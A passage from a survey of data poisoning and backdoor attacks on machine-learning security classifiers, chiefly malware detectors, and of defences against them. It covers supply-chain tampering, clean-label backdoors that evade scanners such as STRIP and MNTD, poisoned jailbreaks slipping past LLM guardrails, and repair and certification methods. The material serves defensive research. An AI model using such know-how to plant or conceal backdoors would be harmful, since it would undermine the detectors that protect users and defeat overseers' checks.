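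A language model that screened the submitted jailbreaks missed about 10% of the poisoned ones. Replacing the second model with one trained to ignore embedded instructions worked better and cut false alarms on the law questions from 98% to 0%. However, the attack text was fixed in advance, and Huang and colleagues expect an attacker who adapted it to the defence to do better. They knew of no earlier work on attackers who can change only the unsafe examples, and both guardrails they tested come from Meta, so it is unclear how far these numbers apply to other products.

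### Malicious code in files and libraries

Many Python programs save models in a format called pickle, and a pickle file can contain instructions that the computer carries out while loading it. Opening an untrusted pickle file is therefore like running an untrusted program. A format that stores only numbers removes this danger, but it preserves any backdoor in the numbers.

Some models come with their own code, which the user has to run. *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (2026) describes malicious model code that finds secrets in the user's data during fine-tuning, even when the published weights are clean. A security team might fine-tune a model on its own computers because its incident records contain passwords and access keys, but this code would still expose them.

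Settings and prompt templates are easy to overlook because they look like documentation. In *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026) altered only a settings file and a wrapper, the script that prepares a model's input and passes on its answer. Together, the two files changed the output of fifteen language and image models after the models had produced it. In a triage system, such a script could replace "malicious" with "benign" before an analyst saw the answer. Checking the weights against the developer's hash would not reveal the tampering, because the weights would be genuine.

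Attackers already use ordinary malicious code against people who work with AI. Arif and colleagues cite a 2022 compromise of software that the machine-learning library PyTorch depends on, which let attackers steal login keys. *Inside a malicious Claude Code-branded extension and its persistent SSH backdoor* (Microsoft, 2026) analyses an add-on that used the name of Anthropic's coding assistant and gave attackers lasting remote access to the computer. In that title, "backdoor" means a hidden way to log in, not a rule in a model. *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026) describes attackers who broke into exposed servers that pass requests to language models, then stole credentials and mined cryptocurrency.

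Malicious code can also cause a model to learn misbehaviour. In *(A)iSpy*, Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) built a hostile extension for ONNX Runtime, a program for training and running models. The extension scanned the training data for a hidden mark and greatly increased the influence of any example that carried it. A single planted image then produced a backdoor with a success rate above 97% on each of three standard image collections. Without the extension, one poisoned image would normally have almost no effect.

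Five malware scanners did not flag the extension, and the tools the researchers used to inspect the training data and trained models did not detect the attack. Removing the library afterwards would not help, because the backdoor would already be in the weights. The attack requires the victim to install the hostile extension, and someone who can run code on a company's training machine could simply steal its data instead. Rahaman and colleagues reply that monitoring software looks for unexpected files and network connections, whereas their extension only does arithmetic on a model's numbers, as legitimate extensions do.

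## What an attacker needs and what has happened in practice

Sceptics doubt that poisoning is worth an attacker's trouble, because there is usually an easier way to get the same result.

### The sceptical case

To get past a detector, a malware author can pack the program, scrambling its contents with a ready-made tool. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, point out that packing evades antivirus products with less effort than any attack on machine learning. Google's Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, describes packing tools that come with a warranty and underground services that test malware against every antivirus product.

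A poisoner has no guarantee of success. The poisoner has to get files into a collection chosen by unknown rules and past filters that cannot be tested in advance, then wait for a new release to find out whether the attack worked. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers overwhelmingly prefer cheaper and more reliable methods, such as phishing and stolen passwords, to sophisticated attacks on a model. Even evaders seem to use simple methods. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) cites earlier work that found no concrete evidence of a real intruder using a model's gradients, which show how to change an input most effectively, to get past an intrusion detector.

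Raff and colleagues estimate risk by multiplying the probability of an attack by the harm it would do. Let *A* be a model's accuracy, *p* the share of its inputs that are attacks, and *z* the accuracy lost by hardening it. If all errors are equally harmful and attacks always fool the ordinary model, hardening is worthwhile only when *z* is less than *Ap*. For a model with 95% accuracy and 1% of inputs that are attacks, *z* must be below 0.95 percentage points. For poisoning, they set *p* at about zero, so almost no loss of accuracy would be justified.

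That value of *p* is a judgement based partly on the lack of known cases. Raff and colleagues also consider the average company, and mainly an attacker who tampers with data the company has already collected. An antivirus vendor, by contrast, accepts files from strangers. Raff and colleagues recognise that an attacker could poison data at the source. They expect this to take a stronger attack or a corrupt labeller, but label spoofing doesn't require a corrupt labeller.

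### How much access attackers have

Many papers give the attacker more access than real attackers are likely to have. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) compared published attacks with survey answers from 271 people who work with AI, about 14% of them at cybersecurity companies. In an earlier review of 16 poisoning papers, mostly about images, 13 let the attacker alter 10% to 30% of the training data, and the other three allowed more. Of 32 backdoor papers, 20 assumed 10% to 30%. Yet 71.6% of the respondents said outsiders could not access their training data, and only 6.6% said it was public.

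Among the respondents who blocked outside access to their training data, 47% used no public data, but about 17% still took more than half of that data from public sources. Almost half of all respondents also fine-tuned models made by someone else.

Some recent experiments also assume a strong attacker. Yang, Lie and Papernot's study of drift detectors assumed that the attacker knew 10% of the original training files and supplied every file added in retraining. They did this to isolate the effect of poisoning, so their results don't show how often a real attacker would succeed. Kozák and Jureček cite a malware backdoor that needed 15% of the training data. *Multi-Faceted Studies on Data Poisoning can Advance LLM Development* (2025) argues that poisoning research on language models also assumes too much attacker access, since developers usually control their training data carefully. *Just How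 Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2020) compared attacks and found that their reported success often depended on particular, sometimes unrealistic, training set-ups.

Dolejš, Jureček and Lórencz (2026), in *Gray-Box Poisoning of Continuous Malware Ingestion Pipelines*, tested a weaker attacker, who has only public data and a stand-in for the vendor's detector. They altered malware and added it to the training data with the label "benign". When these files made up 2.85% of the data, the detector caught 86.0% of malware, down from 94.7%. When the files were labelled correctly, the same kind of attack did no noticeable damage.

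Even the 86.0% figure overstates the harm, because the false positive rate also fell, from 3.2% to 0.9%, and the AUC barely changed, from 0.9922 to 0.9918. The poisoned detector therefore ranked files almost as well as before, and much of the loss came from a higher threshold. More heavily altered files, at poisoning rates of up to 6.7%, lowered detection by less than two percentage points.

According to *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025), most research on attacks concerns evasion, whereas practitioners worry most about poisoning and model theft. Their worry is weak evidence of danger, and it may depend on their background. In *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) found that professionals with a background in security were more concerned about attacks on machine learning, while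 a background in machine learning made no clear difference. They surveyed only 12 people, so this finding is at most a hint.

### A budget in files

Yang, Wang and colleagues point out that an attacker does not need access to a vendor's pipeline if the vendor collects files from the public. The difficulty is getting enough planted files into the training set.

Suppose a vendor trains on 20 million files chosen at random from one year of a public feed that receives 560,000 files a day. Dolejš and colleagues cite 560,000 as an estimate of new malware samples per day. This example uses it in place of the intake of a public scanning service, which may be larger because it also includes harmless files. The feed collects about 204 million files in the year, so each has a 9.8% chance of selection.

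Let *F* be the number of files in the feed, *N* the size of the training set and *r* the poisoning rate the attack requires. The attacker needs *rN* planted files in the training set, and each submission has a chance of *N*/*F* of getting there. On average, the attacker must therefore submit:

*rN* ÷ (*N*/*F*) = *rF*

If training samples are selected at random from the feed, an attacker who wants to poison a given share of the training set has to supply the same share of the feed, regardless of the training set's size. The table applies this to poisoning rates from published experiments.

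| Attack | Poisoning rate | Planted files among 20 million | Submissions per day for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarm on one Android app, through label spoofing | 0.015% | 3,000 | 84 |
| Wrong verdict on one Windows program, through label spoofing | 0.06% | 12,000 | 336 |
| Clean-label backdoor for one malware family | 0.1% | 20,000 | 560 |
| Clean-label backdoor for any malware | 1% | 200,000 | 5,600 |
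| Altered malware labelled "benign" | 2.85% | 570,000 | 15,960 |
| Clean-label poisoning to hide one file | 8.7% | 1.74 million | 48,720 |
| Backdoor cited by Kozák and Jureček | 15% | 3 million | 84,000 |

One person with a script could plausibly produce a few hundred altered files a day. Producing several thousand a day for a year would take a serious operation, and the last two attacks in the table would require a noticeable share of everything the feed receives. These file counts therefore support the sceptics' doubts about many of the published attacks, but not about the narrow ones at the top of the table.

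These numbers are based on the assumption that an attack needs the same share of a large training set as of a small one. None of the experiments in the table tested this with 20 million files. If the number of planted files mattered instead, as it did for language models, the narrow attacks would take far fewer submissions. Getting 100 copies of one program into the training set would take about 1,000 submissions in total, and getting five in would take about 50.

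Filtering new training files can force an attacker to submit more of them. Dolejš and colleagues had three detectors examine each new file and admitted it only if they agreed. This stopped 95.6% of the most heavily altered malware while keeping 84.5% of clean files. If the filter worked equally well against the backdoor for one malware family, the attacker would have to submit about 10,600 files a day instead of 560. That is uncertain, because the backdoor uses harmless programs. The 95.6% figure also does not apply to the lightly altered files that did the most damage in their test.

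The chance of selection may also differ from 9.8%. A vendor that prefers files found on many customers' computers would select very few of the attacker's. But in the retraining scheme that Yang, Lie and Papernot studied, the vendor adds the files that differ most from its existing data, so an attacker might raise the chance by submitting unusual ones. Removing near-duplicates would weaken the label-spoofing attacks most.

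### False alarms that spread between antivirus products

The best-documented misuse of a public scanning service caused false alarms in antivirus products. It began with tests of how much vendors copied one another. A German computer magazine created a harmless file, asked the Russian company Kaspersky to flag it as malicious and uploaded it to VirusTotal. Kaspersky analyst Kalkuhl (2010) reported that more than 20 scanners flagged the file some months later. The magazine's results were public by October 2009.

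Kaspersky then ran its own test and showed the results to journalists in Moscow in January 2010. Reuters later reported that the company had created ten harmless files and flagged them as malicious on VirusTotal. Within a week and a half, as many as 14 other companies had declared them dangerous. Kaspersky Lab (2015) puts the number of files at 20. Both numbers could be right if the company flagged only ten of the 20. KrebsOnSecurity (2015) says the magazine made the ten files, but it appears to merge the two tests.

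Kaspersky said it wanted to draw attention to vendors that blocked files only because others did. In Securelist's *Cascading false positives*, Kalkuhl and David Harley of rival ESET wrote that most of the industry agreed about the problem. They did not blame VirusTotal, whose makers had never endorsed using it to validate samples. Panda Security's *Automated false positives* said the problem was industry-wide and that no vendor, including Kaspersky, was immune.

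Dr.Web, another Russian antivirus company, carried out a similar test in 2012 or earlier. Its chief executive, Boris Sharov, told KrebsOnSecurity that the company sent a testing laboratory two slightly modified clean files and told the laboratory they were clean. Seven products flagged them at once, and about half of all products did a week later. Sharov said that Dr.Web itself never flagged the files.

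In 2012 and 2013, someone used the same weakness to cause damage. Kaspersky's chief executive, Eugene Kaspersky, recounts in *The abracadabra of anonymous sources* (2015) that the company's researchers received several dozen doctored files over several months, through VirusTotal and other exchanges. The files were copies of legitimate programs, including the Steam gaming client, with malicious code added. Kaspersky's systems stored them as malware. When the real developers released updates, the new versions resembled the stored files, and in November 2012 Kaspersky's products began to flag those versions.

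Other companies described similar problems to Reuters. In March 2013, Microsoft's antivirus program quarantined harmless printer code because it resembled a doctored copy that Microsoft had already classified as malicious. Microsoft's researchers later found thousands of doctored files. Avast found a wide range of doctored network drivers. AVG reported about four waves of bad samples a year for roughly four years. The waves stopped in early 2013, after AVG introduced special filters. Vendors met privately in Berlin in October 2013 to compare findings but could not identify the sender.

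In August 2015, Reuters published accusations by two anonymous former Kaspersky employees. They said the company had secretly tricked rivals into false alarms for more than ten years, most actively from 2009 to 2013, and that Eugene Kaspersky had ordered some of the attacks. By their account, company researchers studied rivals' software, added bad code to common programs and anonymously sent the results to VirusTotal. The former employees named Microsoft, AVG and Avast among the targets but would not describe any specific attack in detail. Reuters had no evidence linking Kaspersky to the printer incident.

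Kaspersky Lab denied everything and said it had been a victim itself. When Reuters followed up with emails from anonymous sources, Kaspersky Lab (2015) replied that the emails might not be genuine. Symantec had also investigated the attacks, and one of its managers said in a comment quoted by SecurityWeek that the company had suspects but Kaspersky was not among them. John Hawes of the testing organisation Virus Bulletin doubted that any vendor would gain much from such a campaign, and Sharov doubted that Kaspersky had deliberately attacked its rivals.

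Accounts from several competing companies establish that doctored files circulated and caused false alarms. The 2010 test, which Kaspersky made public, shows that vendors copied verdicts. Kaspersky's responsibility for the later files is only alleged.

None of these accounts describes a learned classifier that trained on the files, so the episode is not a proven case of poisoning a trained model. Some products copied other companies' verdicts, and others compared new files with stored malware. The second method works much like a nearest-neighbour classifier, which explains why a few dozen files could have such a large effect. However, someone did get false "malicious" labels attached to near-copies of harmless software on VirusTotal, as the label-spoofing experiments did a decade later.

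### Attempts on learned filters

The clearest evidence of an attack on a learned classifier in use comes from Gmail. Bursztein reports that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly try to mislead Gmail's filter by reporting huge amounts of spam as legitimate. Google saw at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. Bursztein does not say how many reports the spammers sent or whether any spam got through as a result.

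A spammer with many accounts can supply the wrong labels directly, without having to fool dozens of antivirus engines as an attacker poisoning a malware feed would. Bursztein recommends limiting how many examples each user can contribute. This would make the attack more expensive, though he notes that limits on how often attackers can probe a service have encouraged a trade in fake accounts.

In an earlier survey, *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues asked 139 practitioners whether anyone had circumvented their AI systems. Two (1.4%) described poisoning. One gave a vague answer, and the other said that employees of a partner company who labelled training data felt threatened by automation and delayed or sabotaged the work. The description does not identify the model's purpose, so the model may have had nothing to do with security.

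A third respondent described a malware detector that performed worse than its predecessor because one malware family was over-represented in its training data. The imbalance came from a badly configured filter, not an attack. The mistake affected the model's release, which suggests that too many files of one kind can degrade a real detector as well as an experimental one.

### Why so few cases are known

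Raff and colleagues found no case in which an attacker poisoned a model without full knowledge of it. They started from a public list of real-world attacks kept by the research organisation MITRE, added well-known papers, and ended with eight cases. They excluded attacks carried out by hand, such as when Twitter users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to write racist messages. The eight cases do not include the Gmail attempts that Bursztein had described five years earlier. A review like this can miss public cases, and it cannot include those that companies have not disclosed.

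Public databases have the same limitation. The AI Incident Database held 1,130 incidents by the end of 2024, but it depends on reports from journalists, users and researchers, as *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) explains. These people usually cannot see a vendor's training data. Vendors can, but they have little reason to announce that someone corrupted their product.

Some victims may not recognise an attack. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* cites a study in which 24% of practitioners had not heard of any of the common attacks on machine learning. Records may also be deleted before anyone needs them. European law requires operators of certain AI systems to keep logs for at least six months. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that this may be too short to trace a gradual attack. They are writing about AI agents, but a vendor that trains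 on a year of files would face the same problem.

The known cases also likely over-represent attacks that cause false alarms, relative to attacks that hide malware, because people notice false alarms. Microsoft learned of its false alarm because customers called to complain about their printers. If a backdoor lets one malware family through, no customers call to complain, and an analyst who later finds the malware will probably treat it as an ordinary miss, since every detector misses some files.

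The lack of reported poisoning attacks reveals little by itself. Suppose attackers had secretly poisoned 20 detectors, and each attack independently had a 5% chance of becoming public. The chance of hearing about none of them would be 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or about 36%. If each had a 50% chance of becoming public, it would be about one in a million. Nobody has measured the real chance. We would expect few or no reports if attackers rarely bother with poisoning, as seems likely given that packing and phishing are easier, but we could see much the same if a modest number of attacks had succeeded without becoming public.

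## What checks on data and finished models can and cannot show

A vendor that suspects poisoning can test the detector, filter its training data, scan the finished model for a backdoor, or try to repair the model. Each method relies on an assumption about the attack, and an attacker who knows the method can try to make that assumption false.

### The chance that a test contains the trigger

Suppose a trigger occurs by chance in one file in a million. The probability that a random test set of *n* files contains it at least once is:

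1 − (1 − 10<sup>−6</sup>)<sup>*n*</sup>

This is 1% for 10,000 files and 18% for 200,000 files, the size of EMBER's test set. A builder would need about 3 million files to reach 95%.

Even a test set that contains the trigger may not reveal the backdoor. If the trigger is in a harmless file, the backdoored detector correctly calls the file benign. Only a malicious file with the trigger can expose the backdoor, and EMBER's test set has 100,000 malicious files, so the probability that it includes such a file falls to just under 10%. At the strict threshold, the EMBER detector already misses about 7,000 of the malicious files, and nobody would notice one more. One in a million is also a generous assumption, because an attacker can choose a combination of values that no existing file has.

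A test set from the same feed as the training data may even favour the poisoned detector. If a builder splits a poisoned feed at random, both the training and test sets will contain planted files. Harmless programs that carry the trigger have correct labels, and the backdoored detector classifies them correctly. Spoofed files have false labels, so a detector that has learned those labels scores higher on them than one that classifies the files correctly. If 1% of the test files had false labels, learning those labels could raise a detector's measured accuracy by up to one percentage point.

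### Filtering the training data

Planted files usually share a trigger, so a filter can look for files that are unusually alike or that differ from the rest. Severi and colleagues tried three such filters on their own attack, with 6,000 planted files among EMBER's 300,000 benign ones. An isolation forest repeatedly splits the data at random and flags files that end up alone after few splits. Spectral signatures, a method from image recognition, finds the direction in which the files vary most and discards the 15% that stand out most along it. The third, HDBSCAN, looks for dense clusters.

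A filter that chose files at random would remove the same share of planted files as of other harmless files, so the two shares need to be compared. For the LightGBM detector, they were:

| Filter | Independent pattern: planted files removed | Other harmless files removed | Combined pattern: planted files removed | Other harmless files removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation forest | 100% | 4% | 3% | 3% |
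| Spectral signatures | 16% | 15% | 5% | 15% |
| HDBSCAN | 64% | 34% | 27% | 38% |

The isolation forest worked against the independent pattern, and the retrained detector caught 99% of triggered malware, up from 59%. But no filter did meaningfully better than chance, and two did worse than chance, against the weaker but stealthier combined pattern.

The isolation forest's success depended on limiting the features it examined. Severi and colleagues gave the filters only the 32 features that mattered most to the detector, assuming that an attacker would use those. When the isolation forest examined all the features, it found about 1% of the planted files.

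*Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments* describes a more elaborate filter that needs no trusted data. It uses the most important features to group the files labelled benign, and treats the largest group as clean. It then trains a detector on that group and all the malware, and measures the detector's error on each remaining group. It adds the groups with the lowest error to the training set and repeats the process until 80% of the groups are included. Planted files should be among the last to be added, because a detector that has not learned the backdoor is less likely to classify them as benign.

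On a tenth of EMBER, discarding the remaining groups cut the attack success rate of the independent patterns from 25–99% to 6–21%. A variant that also looked for groups with an unusual effect on training did better, cutting the success rate of the combined pattern from 49% to 1.5% at a poisoning rate of 4%. These figures are averages of only two runs per attack. On botnet traffic, the basic filter cut the success rate from 51–88% to at most 6.5%.

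After filtering, however, the EMBER detector flagged about 2% of harmless files. Discarding unusual groups also discards unusual legitimate software, so the detector trains on fewer examples of it. The researchers also tried keeping the suspicious files and replacing their most important values with values from trusted files. This lowered the false positive rate to about 1.7%, but often left the attack as strong as before or made it stronger. With the combined pattern at a 1% poisoning rate, the attack's success rate rose from 9% to 36%.

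The filter also relies on all files labelled malicious being unpoisoned. That fits a clean-label backdoor, but not label spoofing that makes harmless apps look infected, because those planted files are labelled malicious. Even a clean-label attacker could adapt by building the trigger partly from unimportant features. The planted files would then be less likely to form a group, though the backdoor would probably be weaker.

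*Make Data Reliable* reports better figures for a filter that uses SHAP, the attribution method with which Severi and colleagues designed their triggers. The filter flags suspicious files, identifies the pattern they share, and removes every file that contains it. On two datasets that the researchers had poisoned, it removed more than 99% of the planted files and fewer than 0.1% of the others. Because the method depends on a shared pattern, it would have less to detect if an attacker used several triggers or planted near-copies of one program without any trigger.

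### Scanning the model or its inputs

A buyer of a finished detector may have no training data to filter. Some scanners examine the model itself, and others check its input files for triggers.

STRIP, an input scanner, mixes each incoming file's features with those of many clean files. If the file contains a strong trigger, nearly every mixture should get the same verdict, whereas an ordinary file's verdict should vary. Yang and colleagues tested STRIP on their Android detector at a setting that wrongly rejected 15% of clean apps. It missed 34% of triggered apps with an ordinary backdoor and at least 88% with Jigsaw Puzzle, the backdoor that protects a single malware family. Jigsaw Puzzle's trigger needs the traits of that family, so it is unlikely to dominate when STRIP mixes an app with random clean ones.

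Jigsaw Puzzle also evaded MNTD, the model scanner that learns to tell clean detectors from backdoored ones by their outputs on a set of queries. Even when Yang and colleagues gave MNTD the 2,171 features from which the attacker could build a working trigger, its AUC stayed between 0.48 and 0.56. Neural Cleanse, which searches for a small change that pushes every input into the same class, was also ineffective. Jigsaw Puzzle is designed not to have such a change.

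The largest test of model scanners was TrojAI, a programme that IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, started in 2020. Reese and colleagues describe its results. The organisers trained clean and backdoored models, gave research teams some of them, labelled as clean or backdoored, and kept others hidden. The teams submitted scanners, which a US government standards institute ran on the hidden models. Several rounds used security classifiers, including detectors of malicious PDFs, malicious Android apps and botnet traffic. The organisers planted clean-label backdoors in these classifiers, choosing the triggers with Severi and colleagues' methods.

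Weight analysis, one of the two approaches the teams mostly settled on, computes statistics of a model's weights, such as their average and spread, and trains a second classifier to recognise values typical of backdoored models. It is quick and needs no inputs. In three rounds that Reese and colleagues list as malware detection, one team's version had AUCs of 0.99, 0.99 and 0.72. The combined pattern was again the hardest to find. The organisers tried existing scanners while preparing the Android round, and the best one had an AUC of 0.87 overall but 0.62 against that pattern.

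The two scores of 0.99 show that a poisoned network can contain clear traces of its backdoor. But the scanner had learned from models that the organisers built in much the same way as the hidden ones. A customer with one commercial detector rarely has clean and backdoored versions to compare it with. In later rounds, the organisers supplied fewer examples, sometimes only one clean and one backdoored model. Reese and colleagues found that scanners were very sensitive to details such as the learning rate used in training, and that methods developed for images needed a lot of work to adapt to language.

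Trigger inversion, the other approach, searches for an input pattern that produces the attacker's verdict. It takes much more computing, but it was arguably the most successful approach in the competition, especially as the models grew. However, clean models can have natural backdoors, so finding a pattern that works does not prove that anyone planted it.

The competition also required planted backdoors to work reliably. The organisers later ran the scanners on models whose backdoors usually failed. For a group of question-answering models, the median fall in AUC was less than 0.05. For large language models, the four best scanners had each scored a perfect AUC of 1.0 on the original test, but the worst of the four did no better than guessing on 12 models with weaker backdoors. This is a small sample, but unreliable backdoors matter for malware classifiers because an attacker who can send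 many versions of a file may need only a few to get through.

All the security models in TrojAI were neural networks, so its results do not show whether a scanner could find a backdoor in a detector made of decision trees. A scan also could not rule out the cryptographic backdoors that a dishonest trainer might plant.

### Repairing a model after training

A buyer might try to remove a backdoor without finding out whether there is one. Further training on clean files can leave a backdoor intact, so *PBP* (Nguyen, Tran and colleagues, 2024) presents a repair method for malware classifiers that first tries to locate the weights responsible.

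PBP uses a record that many neural networks keep of the average and spread of the signals that passed through each layer during training. In a poisoned network, this record includes the effects of the planted files. The repair has two stages:

1. The defender trains a new network on a small set of clean files and makes its signals match those of the suspect network. The weights that change most in this process are the likeliest to carry the backdoor.
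2. The defender adds random noise to the suspect network and trains it on the clean files. On alternate passes, the likely backdoor weights move in the opposite direction from the one that would reduce the errors.

The second stage updates the weights θ by the rule θ ← θ − η*m*∇*L*, where ∇*L* is the direction in which the error *L* grows fastest and η is the step size. The factor *m* is −1 for the suspected weights on alternate passes and 1 otherwise. Reversing the updates to the suspected weights on every pass would damage the network's ordinary performance too much.

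Nguyen and colleagues tested PBP on neural networks with the combined pattern on EMBER and with Jigsaw Puzzle on Android apps. The defender had clean files equal to 10% of the training set. The attack success rates were:

| Data | Poisoning rate | Before repair | After ordinary further training | After PBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMBER | 0.5% | 99.2% | 99.5% | 17.8% |
| EMBER | 1% | 98.8% | 99.5% | 15.4% |
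| EMBER | 5% | 99.4% | 99.9% | 17.6% |
| Android | 0.5% | 82.9% | 81.5% | 3.8% |
| Android | 1% | 99.9% | 100% | 13.3% |
| Android | 5% | 99.7% | 100% | 0.9% |

The reduction to "almost 0%" in the paper's summary applies only to the best Android results. Accuracy on ordinary files fell from about 99% to 96.5% on EMBER and from 98.5% to just under 97% on Android. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the loss to harmless files that the repaired network flags. Half of EMBER's test files are harmless, so if all the additional errors were false alarms, the false positive rate rose by about 5 percentage points, which is too much for a commercial antivirus product. Twenty more passes of ordinary training on the Android files brought accuracy back to between 97.5% and 98.2%, and the attack still succeeded at most 8.3% of the time.

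The EMBER result is also hard to interpret because even an unpoisoned network misclassified up to 90% of the triggered malware. The trigger consists of features typical of harmless software, so it works mostly as evasion. Removing only the backdoor should therefore have lowered the attack success rate to about 90%, but PBP lowered it to 15%. PBP evidently made the network more likely to flag files in general, which would also explain the false alarms. The Android result is better evidence of repair because the trigger had almost no effect on a clean network there.

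Jigsaw Puzzle was thus easier to remove than to detect. Simpler repair methods also sometimes removed it, though not reliably at the lower poisoning rates. But Nguyen and colleagues tested only one malware family and poisoned at least 0.5% of the data, while the original attack needed only 0.1%.

PBP also requires clean files with trustworthy labels. For Android, about 1,000 were enough, which analysts could plausibly check by hand. Nguyen and colleagues leave open what would happen if an attacker had poisoned those files as well. Another repair method, Selective Amnesia, needs more clean data. It trains a network on random labels until it forgets both its task and the backdoor, then retrains it for the task on clean data. *Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments* reports a test on a botnet detector in which clean data equal to 1% of the training set did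 not stop the attack, and 5% cut its success rate only from about 65% to 30%.

Repair methods struggle partly because the defender has no triggered files and has to guess which neurons respond to the trigger. Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025) report in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* that existing methods often pick the wrong neurons. Their method, which they tested only on images, estimates the trigger's effect by calculating the smallest internal change that would push all clean inputs into one class.

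TrojAI also held rounds on repairing models. The organisers scored each method by "fidelity", the share of the attack's success that the repair removed multiplied by the share of ordinary accuracy that it kept. A repair that cut an attack's success from 100% to 20% and accuracy from 90% to 81% would score 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72. One team scored at least 0.94 on street-sign classifiers by correcting the network's internal signals as it ran. The best score in a table of results for large language models was 0.52. Reese and colleagues conclude that complete removal remains unsolved, and that a defender cannot be certain a repaired model is clean.

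### How researchers evaluate defences

The published success rates of backdoor defences may be too optimistic. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on these defences, nearly all from leading AI and security conferences between 2018 and 2025. More than 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, or on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. Only about 20% of the papers used ImageNet, which is harder. Most evaluations used simple, visible triggers and attackers who could change the labels. Researchers rarely tested defences against clean-label attacks, and almost never against attackers who knew about the defence.

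For a malware vendor, the last two gaps are the most serious, because the vendor's attacker often can't choose labels and malware authors routinely study the products they want to get past. Few papers reported how much time or memory a defence needed, so a vendor could not easily judge whether the defence would work on millions of files.

Abad and colleagues also ran more than 3,000 experiments testing representative defences against five common attacks. Performance varied greatly with the set-up, and defences that did well on easy images often did much worse on harder ones. The experiments used only images, so they do not measure how any defence would perform on malware. Given these results, though, it is risky to assume that a defence that works on digits or small photographs would work on program files.

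Almost 60% of the defences in the review work on a model after training, about a third change the training itself, and fewer than 5% clean the data beforehand. The focus on post-training defences suits a customer who has bought a finished model. A vendor that trains its own detector could act earlier, but there are fewer methods for those stages.

### A limit that no learning method can avoid

Better filters and scanners may close some of these gaps, but Kearns and Li's theorem applies to every learning method. A simple case shows why no builder can guarantee an error rate below ε once the attacker's share β of the training data reaches ε/(1 + ε).

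Suppose that one kind of file makes up a share ε of all files, and that nothing except its labels in the training data indicates whether it is malicious. Honest examples make up a share 1 − β of the training data, so correctly labelled files of this kind make up (1 − β)ε. The attacker spends the entire share β on identical files with the opposite label. The two groups are equally large when:

β = (1 − β)ε, which gives β = ε/(1 + ε)

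The training data now look the same whichever label is true, so any learning method can only guess. If it guesses wrong, it misclassifies every file of this kind, and its error rate is ε. A filter cannot help, because the honest and the planted files differ only in their labels. In a training set of EMBER's size, an attacker would need about 5,940 planted files to cause an error rate of 1%.

By the same reasoning, an attacker needs few mislabeled examples to target a rare kind of file. If that kind makes up one file in a million, a training set of 20 million files contains about 20 correctly labeled examples, and about 20 mislabeled ones would produce a tie.

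This argument describes a worst case. Real files usually resemble other files, which gives a detector more evidence than the disputed labels alone. The builder can also look beyond the training data, for example by having an analyst examine a few of the disputed files. The argument assumes that the attacker can attach false labels, so it applies to label spoofing but not to clean-label poisoning.

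### Certifying a verdict by majority vote

Some defences come with a proof that a limited amount of poisoning cannot change a given verdict. One of them, Deep Partition Aggregation, divides the training files into *k* groups and trains one sub-model on each. The sub-models vote on every new file. Each file's group has to depend only on the file itself, for example on its hash, so that adding one file does not move the others. Each sub-model's training also has to be repeatable, with the same random choices every time.

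A planted file then affects only one group and can change at most one vote. Suppose the winning verdict gets *a* votes and the other gets *b*. Each changed vote takes one from the winner and gives one to the loser, so it reduces the lead by two. After *r* planted files, the winner still has at least *a* − *r* votes and the loser at most *b* + *r*. The verdict is therefore safe as long as:

*a* − *r* > *b* + *r*, or *r* < (*a* − *b*)/2

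If 1,000 sub-models vote 800 to 200, the lead is 600, so *r* must be less than 300. Planting 299 files therefore cannot change the verdict, whatever they contain and however they are labelled, but planting 300 could tie the vote. Deleting a file also counts as one change, while replacing a file counts as two because the old and new versions may belong to different groups.

The guarantee does not depend on recognising a trigger, so it covers attacks not yet invented. In a training set of EMBER's size, 299 files would be far more than the five false copies of TikTok or the 100 copies of a single Windows program that were enough in the label-spoofing experiments, but far fewer than the 6,000 files in the main malware backdoor experiments.

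However, each sub-model learns from very little data. If a builder divided EMBER's 600,000 labelled files among 1,000 sub-models, each would get 600. Such models make more mistakes and disagree more often, which reduces the lead that the guarantee depends on. Using 10,000 sub-models would leave 60 files for each. If those sub-models voted 5,100 to 4,900, the verdict would withstand only 99 planted files, despite the tenfold increase in votes.

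Measured guarantees are small. *Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments* cites a test on CIFAR-10 in which 250 sub-models could certify half of the images against nine added or deleted training examples. The paper rules out certified defences for security products because they lose too much performance to meet vendors' strict limits on false alarms. Splitting the data may particularly harm malware detection, where some malware families have only a few known samples. If a family has 20 samples and the data is split among 1,000 sub-models, at least 980 will be trained on none of them and may outvote the rest.

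A certified verdict can also be wrong. If 800 sub-models wrongly call a malicious file benign, the certificate is as strong as it would be for a correct answer. To know whether a tolerance of 299 files is enough, the vendor needs an upper limit on how many files an attacker has planted, and a feed that accepts anonymous submissions does not provide one.

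## What provenance records, signatures and rules can establish

A vendor that cannot tell planted files from legitimate ones can still record where each file came from and what happened to it. Security engineers call this kind of checkable history provenance. Software companies already keep provenance records for ordinary programs, and most of their methods also work for datasets and model weights, because these are files too.

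### How the records work

A file's hash changes if even one byte of the file changes. A customer can therefore detect any alteration to a downloaded model by comparing its hash with the published one. But an attacker who can replace the model on a website can often replace the published hash too. To guard against this, the publisher signs the hash with a secret key, and the customer checks the signature with a public key obtained separately.

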